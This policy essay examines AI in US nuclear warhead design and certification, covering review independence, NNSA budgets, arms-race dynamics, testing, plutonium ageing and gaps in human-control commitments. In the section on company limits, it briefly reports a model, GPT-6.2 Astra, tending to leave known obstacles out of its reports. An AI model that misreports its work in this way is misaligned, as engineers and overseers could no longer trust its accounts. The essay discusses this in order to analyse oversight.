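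If each laboratory misses a fault with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is p² + r × p(1 − p). When p is 10%, a correlation of only 0.3 raises that chance from 1% to 3.7%.

The laboratories could measure how often they miss the same faults by separately using AI to review the same 100 designs, each with a planted fault. If each laboratory missed ten faults and their misses were independent, they would have about one miss in common. If they had six in common, the second laboratory would be catching only four of the ten faults that the first had missed, instead of about nine. Some faults are hard for everybody to find, so the laboratories should repeat the exercise without AI and compare the overlap.

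The simplest way to reduce the correlation is for reviewers to write down what they think could go wrong before they consult the model. Using another company's model for the review might also help, though companies train their models on much of the same public text.

Independent review also depends on which laboratories work on the design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes Aires Tide as "a single cross-enterprise effort" by all three weapons laboratories and the Kansas City plant. That was a sensible way to build a test vehicle, but if the laboratories designed a warhead the same way, neither Los Alamos nor Livermore could review it as an outsider.

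### The case for more AI in review

People working without AI have also made serious mistakes, such as choosing the five-dollar capacitors and failing to record what mattered in Fogbank. Human reviewers can make the same errors as one another. MacKenzie quotes an account of younger designers taking their simulation results to "test-seasoned senior designers for review and confirmation". If a respected senior designer has a blind spot, a whole generation may pick it up, much as two laboratories might pick one up from a shared model.

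Software that flags anomalies can make human review better. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI-assisted colonoscopy, cites multiple randomised trials in which doctors with AI found more adenomas and missed fewer. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in about one more patient out of every 13 with the AI. The review also reports a 39% increase in the removal of a type of polyp whose removal does not prevent cancer. In a laboratory, the equivalent would be extra inspections of sound parts, which would often be an acceptable drawback.

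Forbidding AI would also have drawbacks. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nick or scratch on some component mattered. At half an hour each, answering them would take 75 to 100 hours a month, about half of one designer's working time. An AI that found the most similar past cases could free much of that time for harder problems. Without it, a short-staffed laboratory might rush the decisions.

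But new designers learn which flaws matter by making these small, dull decisions. A laboratory could ask a trainee to judge each scratch and write down the answer before seeing the AI's. This would save less time than letting the AI decide alone, but the trainee would get the practice. Whenever the two disagreed, a senior designer could look at the part or order a test, and the laboratory would build a record of how often each was right.

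## Does faster warhead design make a country safer?

Reviewing an AI's work takes time, but NNSA's leaders want to field new warheads sooner. Their reason is deterrence, since they expect rivals to lose interest in developing new nuclear weapons if the United States can respond quickly. This could work if speed lets a country wait before it builds anything, but it is less likely to work if the country uses its speed to build more new weapons, or if rivals cannot tell whether it is waiting or building.

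### The case for speed

Williams argues in War on the Rocks that faster warhead design makes a country safer, because threats can appear without warning while a warhead takes years to develop. NNSA therefore wants to finish its planned warheads sooner and to devise additional "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" in time to influence what adversaries decide. In his view, Russia and China have less to gain from creating a new threat if they know the United States can quickly field a weapon tailored to it. AI and 3D printing would provide the speed, and he offers Aires Tide as evidence that they can. He calls this a "capabilities race" in science and manufacturing, and says the United States is not in an arms race with either country.

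The strongest form of the argument is about timing. Suppose a rival can field a new kind of weapon in five years, and the United States notices at once but needs fifteen years to field a response. The rival can expect a ten-year advantage. If the United States needed only six years, the advantage would last one year, and the rival might decide that the weapon was not worth its cost.

The word "proportional" suggests a second argument, which supporters of smaller nuclear weapons often make. A rival that used one small weapon might doubt that a president would reply with a very large one, so a smaller American weapon would make the threat of a reply more believable. Critics answer that a president might also be more willing to use a smaller weapon.

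The timing argument holds only if the best answer to a new weapon is another new weapon. If American submarines can still retaliate after any attack, a rival gains little from a new type of warhead, however long it is the only country that has one. The Cold War also gives the argument little support. The United States designed and fielded dozens of warhead types, many of them within a few years, and the Soviet Union kept introducing new weapons of its own. It might have introduced even more if the Americans had been slower, but there is no way to check.

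Designing a warhead faster also does little good if the plants cannot build it. NNSA aims to make 80 plutonium pits (the cores of warheads) a year at two sites, one still unfinished. If a new type needed 400 newly made pits, production would take five years at the full rate, and more than 13 years at the 30 a year planned for Los Alamos alone. Cutting development from years to months, as the Department of Energy aims to do, would not shorten that wait. Reusing old pits would avoid it, but would limit how far designers could depart from existing warheads.

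### What NNSA is speeding up

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, describes the programme behind Williams's argument. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told NNSA to set up a rapid capabilities programme. NNSA merged efforts from two older programmes into one called "rapid and advanced capabilities", which designs and builds prototypes of advanced systems and tries to deliver new weapons sooner. NNSA also formed a team from across its sites to develop prototypes quickly.

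The president's budget proposal of April 2026 asked for $32.8 billion for NNSA, of which $27.4 billion was for weapons.

| Programme | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| All weapons activities | $24.2 billion | $27.4 billion |
| Plutonium pit production | $3.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| W93 submarine warhead | $807 million | $1.1 billion |
| W80-4 cruise missile warhead | $1.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
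| W87-1 land-based missile warhead | $649 million | $913 million |
| Rapid and advanced capabilities | $305 million | $499 million |

The rapid capabilities request is 64% higher than the previous year's, but less than 2% of the weapons budget. Pit production would get almost ten times as much. Most of the budget would go to buildings, equipment and warheads that NNSA had already planned, and AI can speed up only some of that work.

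A new "futures program" would receive $100 million in its first year. Liang finds hints in the program of three new weapons. One is the Nuclear Deterrent System-Air-delivered, probably a bomb for attacking deep bunkers. The other two may match ongoing studies of a warhead called WXX and a future submarine warhead.

In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft spending bill that would give NNSA more than the House version, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. The bill includes $77.1 million for a bomb called the B94. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, reports that a doctoral student found the name in the committee's explanatory statement, apparently its only public appearance. He thinks the B94 is probably the bunker-busting bomb, but nobody in government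 has confirmed this.

None of this is law yet. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Chuck Fleischmann, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, said in October that he expected the bill covering NNSA to pass before 11 December. Congress had also not finished the yearly defence authorisation act in November, and Defense Daily reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it at the same time as defence spending.

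### When a precaution looks like a threat

In a security dilemma, a country takes a step to protect itself, its rivals see a threat and respond, and the first country ends up no safer. This can happen even if none of them wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and when countries cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

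Some of NNSA's work easily meets that standard. Better sensors for detecting secret nuclear tests, for example, threaten only countries that conduct them. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, writes that September's chemical explosion in Nevada should help the United States detect the kind of secret test it accuses China of conducting.

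The bunker-busting bomb is much harder to present as defensive. An NNSA spokesperson told Trevithick that it would ensure that adversaries "cannot place their most valued assets beyond the reach of America's nuclear forces". Those assets may include the command posts from which a country would order retaliation. The United States developed its existing bomb for such targets largely because of one Russian command bunker under a mountain in the Urals. A Russian planner who feared losing that bunker in a first strike could dig deeper, but could also let officers elsewhere order a launch or plan to fire earlier in a crisis, either of which would make Americans less safe.

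The bomb might cause this alarm even if it doesn't work well. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, cited a 2005 National Academies report which found that no penetrating weapon can reliably destroy the deepest targets, although he added that the technology has probably improved. He also says in The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Lists $77.1 Million for New B94 Nuclear Bomb* (2026) that he thinks we are seeing "both qualitative and quantitative arms racing".

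A small calculation shows how faster design could make a country safer or less safe. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back. A country scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it builds alone, 2 if both build, and 0 if only its rival builds. If it believes its rival will hold back with probability q, it can expect 4q from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q) from building. Holding back is better only if q is above two thirds, so a country less confident than that in its rival will build, even though both countries prefer mutual restraint.

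Now suppose both countries can design weapons quickly. A country that held back while its rival built can catch up sooner, so its worst score rises from 0 to 1. Holding back is then worth 4q + (1 − q) and is the better choice when q is above one half. This is the best version of Williams's argument, because a country that can respond quickly can risk trusting its rival a little more.

But speed can also reduce that trust. When a warhead takes fifteen years to produce, rivals can notice the budgets, hearings and construction along the way. If the time falls to two or three years, they may see very little before the weapon appears. Suppose this lowers each country's confidence in the other from 70% to 45%. Both countries would hold back under the slow system but build under the fast one, even though holding back requires less trust there. These numbers are invented, and others could favour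 speed, but the example shows that a country also needs some way to reassure its rivals that it is holding back.

AI makes that reassurance harder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so countries are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. They are writing about a race to build AI far more capable than people, but the same problem applies to AI in warhead design. Satellites can photograph a new missile silo, but they can't show whether a laboratory's software has cut two years from the design of a warhead or produced only useless designs. A cautious rival will assume the software has saved those two years.

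Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because a capability cannot deter rivals who do not know about it. NNSA said it would publish more about the bunker-busting bomb when this was "strategically beneficial to the United States". Williams's article provides some of the publicity that deterrence needs. Russia and China can learn from it that the United States intends to design faster, but not where it will stop.

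The distinction between a capabilities race and an arms race would matter more if the United States kept its new designs on paper. An unbuilt design is less threatening than a deployed weapon, and a country can leave it unbuilt if relations improve. But Williams says that NNSA wants to devise weapons beyond those already planned, and the budget contains money for at least one. Russia and China probably see this as an ordinary arms race, aided by better software.

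### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. China has refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller.

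The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

The treaty's expiry gives each side more reason to worry about the size of the other's arsenal, but it is a weak argument for designing warheads faster. The United States had 3,748 warheads in its stockpile in 2023, and at least 2,198 of them fell outside the treaty's count of deployed weapons. It could respond to a Russian build-up by loading some of its stored warheads onto existing missiles, which would be far quicker than designing a new type, even with AI.

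China has roughly tripled its nuclear arsenal in a few years but still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. The US Defense Department's yearly reports put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 in 2024, and predict more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Daily Sabah also gives a figure of more than 600, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, though counts that high include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement.

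These figures show that China is building quickly, but not that it is designing new warheads quickly, since a country can triple its arsenal by copying a warhead it already has. A faster American design process would do little to counter that growth. It would matter more if China introduced a new kind of weapon that existing American forces could not deter, but the public evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence about numbers.

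### Would AI make nuclear tests more or less likely?

A year after President Trump's testing order, his government had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is not in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but said it would not test unless the United States did. In November 2026, its envoy to the international nuclear agency in Vienna repeated that Russia would respond to any American test and said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*.

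AI could make nuclear tests seem less necessary. If inspectors find an unexpected change in an ageing part, software might locate an old test of a weapon with a similar change, or help scientists choose the subcritical experiment most likely to show whether the change matters. A laboratory director with that evidence would have less reason to tell the president that a nuclear test was necessary. This is probably the best use of AI for the stockpile, and it requires no new warheads.

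AI could also lead the laboratories towards designs that nobody will certify without a test. Suppose an AI proposes a warhead that scores well in simulation but resembles nothing in the test record, which breaks Miller's condition for doing without tests. The laboratory director could reject it, ask for a more familiar version, or say that it needs a test. If the president already wants to test and the Defense Department wants the weapon, the director may come under pressure to say that it needs a test.

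More designs would also mean facing that choice more often. If each new type independently had a 5% chance of leading to a demand for a test, the chance of at least one demand would be 14% with three new types and 46% with twelve. The laboratories could keep the risk low by requiring the AI to stay close to tested designs. They would lose some of the benefit of searching widely, but could still make existing designs cheaper, safer or easier to build.

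An American test would probably help other countries more than it would help the United States. Experts interviewed by Losey (*Experts*, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. China has conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so one more test would add about 2% to China's total and 0.1% to the American total. The number of tests is only a rough measure of knowledge. Machine learning may widen the difference in what each country gains from a test, because a country with little data for checking its models learns more from each new measurement. If AI makes old test data more valuable, the United States has even more reason to keep its rivals from collecting new data.

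Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, argues for nuclear testing for a reason that has little to do with warhead design. In Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026), he argues that old tests also showed which radios, vehicles and hospital machines would survive a nuclear explosion. He says the models engineers use today come from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger. He is not confident that his own company's products would survive, even when they meet the official guidelines.

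He is right that using old data for new equipment is a problem. AI would not fix it, because a model trained on data from the old transistors would have the same gap. But engineers can expose modern electronics to radiation and electrical pulses without a nuclear explosion, and they should first find out how much they can learn that way. Even if they learned more from a full test, rivals would learn from their own tests too.

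### Is ageing plutonium a reason to hurry?

NNSA's other argument for urgency is that plutonium decays. If the pits in existing warheads were about to fail, the United States would need replacements soon, and caution about AI would have a serious drawback.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) does not support that fear. Congress asked JASON, a group of scientific advisers, to review research on how long plutonium pits last. JASON defines the end of a pit's life as the point when ageing has reduced the weapon's performance margin by an unacceptable amount, so the lifetime differs between weapons. Tests before 2010 found no relevant deterioration, but later tests found some effects, and NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021. Five years into that plan, JASON concluded that plutonium in the stockpile appears to be ageing slowly and that the changes do not call present performance into question.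 It expects updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal 2030.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) uses this finding against NNSA. The group, an advocacy organisation that opposes the present plans, says NNSA has repeatedly described new pits as urgently needed to replace ageing ones, and that it tried to withhold the unclassified summary. The group's senior scientist Dylan Spaulding reads JASON as finding that ageing poses no risk to the existing stockpile, and argues that the new pits are really for new warheads.

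Spaulding is right that the summary gives no evidence of an emergency. But he goes further than JASON, which described present performance and asked for more research on future performance. JASON also recommended establishing pit production to give the country options if ageing became a problem later.

The best argument for starting early is that replacement would be slow. At 80 pits a year, NNSA would need about 47 years to replace the pit in each of the 3,748 warheads it had in 2023, so a problem decades away could justify building a factory now. In April 2026 NNSA published a draft environmental study of producing up to 205 pits a year across the two sites, according to Liang, although 80 a year remained national policy. At 205 a year, full replacement would take about 18 years. A country that could produce pits that quickly would have less reason to start replacing them before it knew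 whether they needed it.

Neither rate is a reason to hurry the design of new warheads. The research on ageing depends on experiments, and NNSA's newest equipment for those experiments is late because of problems that no design software would have fixed. According to The Cipher Brief's *What's Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?*, NNSA changed the design of one instrument and then found that the tunnel planned for it was too narrow, which delayed the instrument by about two years. JASON wants the new subcritical experiments done before fiscal 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest.

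JASON also warns that some statistical studies of old data are "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially when the data were collected for another purpose. It wants full documentation and rigorous outside review before such studies inform important decisions. An AI model trained on the same records would need at least as much scrutiny.

### What both sides say about haste

Supporters and opponents of modernising the arsenal disagree about whether the United States needs new warheads or pits, but their views on how to decide overlap. Miller wants outsiders to review the evidence behind stockpile stewardship. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that rushing pit production could endanger workers and neighbours and encourage an arms race. Acton wants the administration to explain its strategy for the B94 and release enough information for a proper debate. Even Williams acknowledges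 the "unforgiving engineering requirements" of warheads.

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts, argues that modernisation should favour innovation over replacing Cold War systems. It identifies opportunities in more reliable warning of attack, forces that are harder to disable, and better tools for arms control. A country with more confidence in its warning systems has less reason to fire early, which makes its rivals safer too. If NNSA and the Defense Department want to adopt AI quickly, these are better areas to do it in than warhead design.

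NNSA is short of people to oversee the work it wants to accelerate. Its federal workforce fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between early fiscal 2025 and early 2026, according to a GAO report covered by Defense Daily. If contractors still employ about 59,000 people, there are now about 34 contractor employees for each federal employee, up from 30. Even at $250,000 each, hiring 236 people to restore the federal workforce would cost about $59 million a year, roughly an eighth of what NNSA requested for rapid capabilities.

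## Which rules govern AI in nuclear weapons, and what do they leave out?

Almost every public promise about AI and nuclear weapons concerns the decision to use the weapons. Governments have said that people will make that decision, but they have said very little about how much AI may do in designing a warhead, approving its parts or drafting a plant's safety analysis. American law holds people responsible for those jobs, whatever software they use, but it sets no clear limit on how much of the work they may hand over to AI.

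### What governments have promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All five have publicly committed to human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The factsheet lists none from Israel or North Korea.

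| Commitment | Status | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | National policy | Britain's nuclear weapons, politically and at all times |
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Joint pledge to other NPT members | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Biden administration policy | The same, for the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
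| US national security AI framework, October 2024 | Binding on agencies until June 2026 | The same as the 2022 review |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Joint statement by two leaders | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Carrying out the president's decisions on use |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Not binding | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
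| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Trump administration policy | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions on use |

Officials often sum up these promises as keeping a "human in the loop". The US Defense Department defined the phrase in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve what it does. Neither definition helps much with warhead design, where there is no target to authorise and the work takes years.

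The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" most naturally refers to warnings of an attack and advice to the president. But a president also needs to know whether the weapons will work, and the laboratories provide that judgement every year in the annual assessment. The promise could therefore be read broadly to require human control of the assessment as well. The three governments probably did not intend this, and none of them appears to have publicly interpreted the promise that way.

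Other wordings are narrower. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement mattered because China had said less than the Western powers on the subject, but it covers only that decision. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This principle applies only to carrying out orders, so the use of a warhead that AI had designed from start to finish would comply with it if people took those actions.

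Russia's wording is the broadest. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", which would cover design and production. But the English text is an unofficial machine translation, and Russia gave no details. Russia has also opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. China said in November 2025 that people must take ultimate responsibility and that relevant weapons must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. In October 2026 an Indian member of parliament told a UN committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026).

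Russia has a point about definitions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what states mean by human control or a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. Each government can therefore decide for itself whether it has kept its commitment.

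### The United Nations and the treaty review

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted for the first time on the dangers of AI in nuclear command. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons.

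Mexico proposed the resolution, which demanded human control. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists France as opposing it in committee, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted against it. Every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Some of these governments had separately promised human control.

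A government can support human control over launch and still object to other countries telling it how to run its command systems, so these votes do not show that any of the nuclear powers wants a machine to decide on launch. They do show that the same governments are unlikely to accept outside rules on warhead design, which they guard even more closely. The resolution does not cover design or production, but it put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next yearly session, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), so countries will have a regular occasion to raise it.

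The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their latest conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The United States, Russia and France made statements on human control in their own national reports, and without an agreed final document these remain separate national promises. The Trump administration made a fairly strong promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out.

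### The American framework that came closest

The Biden administration's rules for AI in national security came closer to covering warhead design than any of the international promises did. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to AI in national security systems, which would normally include a classified laboratory computer. It banned agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. It also required extra safeguards for uses it classed as "high-impact."

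One item on the high-impact list mentioned designing, developing and testing sensitive nuclear materials and devices "at risk of being unintentionally weaponizable". That wording fits a research material that somebody could turn into a weapon, but a lawyer could argue that it left out warheads, which are intended to be weapons. The general definition of high-impact AI fits warheads better, because it covered any AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security or safety. A surrogate model's prediction in a certification file could easily qualify, but a designer's early sketch probably would not.

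For a high-impact use, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and possible failures, and could not use the AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It had to test the AI in realistic conditions, train the people who would use it and guard against automation bias. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate the AI, though only "to the extent practicable". Agencies also had to inventory these uses every year.

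An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would seriously impede critical operations. NNSA might have qualified often because of its heavy workload. But the officer had to justify each waiver in writing and report it to the head of the department within three days, and departments were supposed to publish the number of waivers every year. Congress could have treated a sudden rise as a sign that something was wrong.

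On 5 June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the memorandum behind these rules and its "associated guidance", which presumably included the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, objected to the loss of the framework's concrete steps.

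The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. The promise to keep a human in the loop for launch still stands, because the administration had repeated it only weeks earlier and Congress has written its own version into law. The loss is greater for design and production, because nothing else had required agencies to assess in advance whether a particular use of AI was worth the risk.

The new rules apply to NNSA in general terms because they cover every agency that uses national security systems. Any AI these agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A laboratory could meet that definition with a log and a stop button, even if the engineer responsible for the button had no time to check the designs.

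The president gave officials 90 days, or until early September, to write a policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex. They could restore much of the old framework, in public or in secret. But he also told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", and the Secretary of Energy to use the Genesis Mission to apply AI to national security. An official who wanted to slow the use of AI at a weapons laboratory would find little support in either instruction.

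### Are design and use really separate?

Governments might defend the gap by arguing, with good reason, that design and use are different activities. A president might have minutes to decide on a launch and could not take it back, while designers have years, can repeat their calculations and can scrap a bad design. Fears about launch have a historical basis, since the Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimetr that could enable a launch without further orders once certain conditions were met.

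Experts who met in Washington on 10 February 2026 broadly took this view. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and research groups sorted the uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight categories. They thought that research and development, which included simulating nuclear explosions and studying ageing and safety, "may be less risky", but that support for decisions on nuclear use could pose extreme risks.

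In a paper for the meeting, Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, calls AI in warhead design a logical extension of stockpile stewardship. He expects the United States to benefit most because it has the most data.

But a use of AI can be "less risky" than advising a president on nuclear war and still be dangerous. The Federation's list of uses that the government should try first includes maintenance, logistics, finding software weaknesses and sorting satellite images, but not warhead design. The omission may mean little, since the list only gives examples, but nobody should cite the meeting as approval for AI in certification.

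Safety is the clearest case in which design cannot be separated from use. Every promise of human control over use depends on the warhead being designed and built so that it stays inert until a person gives an order. In the 1961 Goldsboro accident, nobody decided to use a weapon, and a switch damaged by chance may have prevented a detonation. If AI weakened a safety feature and nobody noticed, an accident could set off the warhead even if the rules for the president's decisions were perfect. AI could also weaken the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a weapon, since engineers design those too.

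Reliability also links the two activities. Suppose the laboratories tell military planners that a warhead type has a 95% chance of working. The planners assign two to a target, expecting a 99.75% chance (1 − 0.05²) that at least one will work. If the laboratories missed a flaw because they relied on a surrogate model, and the true figure is 70%, that chance falls to 91% (1 − 0.3²), even if the two warheads fail independently. The chance that both warheads fail is then 36 times what the president believes. The president still makes the decision, as promised, but relies on a reliability estimate that nobody properly checked.

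A model can also move from one activity to the other. A surrogate that designers use for rough estimates might later supply figures to planning software, and then to a display in front of the president. Each step could look like a small convenience. The Federation calls this "function creep" and proposes firebreaks that would stop anyone from moving a tool into a more sensitive job without a new review, new tests and new permission.

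The distinction still justifies forbidding AI to decide on launch while allowing it to search old records or suggest shapes for a test vehicle, but it does not justify leaving all of design and production without rules. The risk in design depends mostly on how much independent evidence people gather between the AI's answer and the final signature. If engineers run the full simulation and test the part, the meeting's relaxed view of research is reasonable. If AI also selects the evidence and drafts the case for certification, most of the reasons for calling design safer no longer apply, because the same software is then checking its own work throughout the years of review.

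SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) found no dedicated international framework for AI in nuclear weapons, and noted that existing efforts mostly concern human control over decisions about using them. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient." An article in War on the Rocks warns that errors can spread unnoticed through complex systems whether or not a person remains in the loop. These critics are mainly worried about nuclear command, but the warning about errors applies at least as well to a weapon design that passes through several laboratories and a factory.

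### What AI companies allow

The published usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, forbid customers from using their products to develop nuclear weapons. These policies are meant to stop a terrorist or a hostile government from getting help. They cannot apply unchanged to a laboratory whose job is to design warheads, so the company behind Aires Tide's commercial model adapted its safeguards, on terms the public has not seen.

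Anthropic has also worked with NNSA to detect misuse. In August 2025 it announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones, to block help with building a bomb while still letting students ask about reactors. NNSA contributed the secret knowledge needed to tell these conversations apart, which Anthropic could not lawfully have obtained alone. Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests.

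This partnership is sensible, but its classifier is used to decide whether a person should get an answer, not to check whether the answer is right. An authorised laboratory engineer could still receive a wrong prediction about an ageing component. Long also thinks AI is unlikely to contribute much to the spread of nuclear weapons without test data and heavy investment in simulation, with China a possible exception. If he is right, companies' rules on public misuse address the less likely way for AI to affect warhead design, because the countries with the data already have the weapons.

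In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the limits a company can set on a government customer. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The dispute was not about warhead design, but the Federation of American Scientists calls it a lesson for everyone working on AI and nuclear weapons because it showed what can happen when a company and the government disagree.

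In the June memorandum, President Trump sided firmly with the government. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

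Part of this is good engineering for a weapons laboratory, because engineers who have tested one version of a model do not want a supplier to replace it overnight. But if a company discovered a serious fault after delivery, such as the tendency OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports, it could not switch the model off or repair it without permission. That is acceptable if someone at the laboratory is warned of the fault and has the authority to stop using the model. The memorandum neither forbids nor requires companies to send such warnings.

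A company's own limits are therefore a weak safeguard for warhead work. The company can change them, the government can choose another supplier, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified contract. The Federation suggests that companies refuse to let their models have launch authority. This is worth doing because companies would give up almost nothing and their employees would have a commitment they can cite, but it would not affect warhead design.

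### Comparing the safeguards

Several safeguards could reach design and production. Some come from critics and some from rules that the American government has already tried elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Closest proposal | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Could another state verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barring AI from certification and safety approval | The laboratories' 2023 AI strategy, in a weaker form | A decision that no person has really made | Slower approvals | It could read the rule but not watch the decision |
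| Separately built checks | The 2024 US framework; Tri-Valley CAREs | Two reviewers with the same blind spot | A second team, model or simulation | An ally might; a rival could not |
| Incident reporting | Federation of American Scientists | Repeating a mistake that others have found | Staff time and some risk of leaks | No, though states could exchange reports |
| Bespoke testing | Federation of American Scientists | A model that is good in general and bad at this job | Months of work on each new model | It could study the method but not the results |
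| Public disclosure | The 2024 US framework; Tri-Valley CAREs | Promises that outsiders cannot check | Revealing weaknesses | It could read the figures but not confirm them |

The first rule would allow only a person to certify a warhead or approve a safety analysis, and no AI's opinion would count as a reason for doing so. It would be the natural counterpart of the ban on AI in launch decisions. The laboratories' own staff took a less strict position in 2023, when they wrote that AI in high-consequence decisions should for now be restricted to validated tools or kept under a person's supervision.

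The rule is hard to apply to drafting. If an AI writes a 200-page case for certification and a director signs it, the laboratory has followed the rule without achieving its purpose. A better rule would require the people who sign to write down their main reasons before they read the AI's draft, and to base each reason on a test or calculation that the AI did not select. If that took a team two weeks, it would add very little to a warhead programme that lasts more than ten years. The requirement would not catch a flaw in the underlying simulation, because the team would probably accept the simulation's results just as the AI did.

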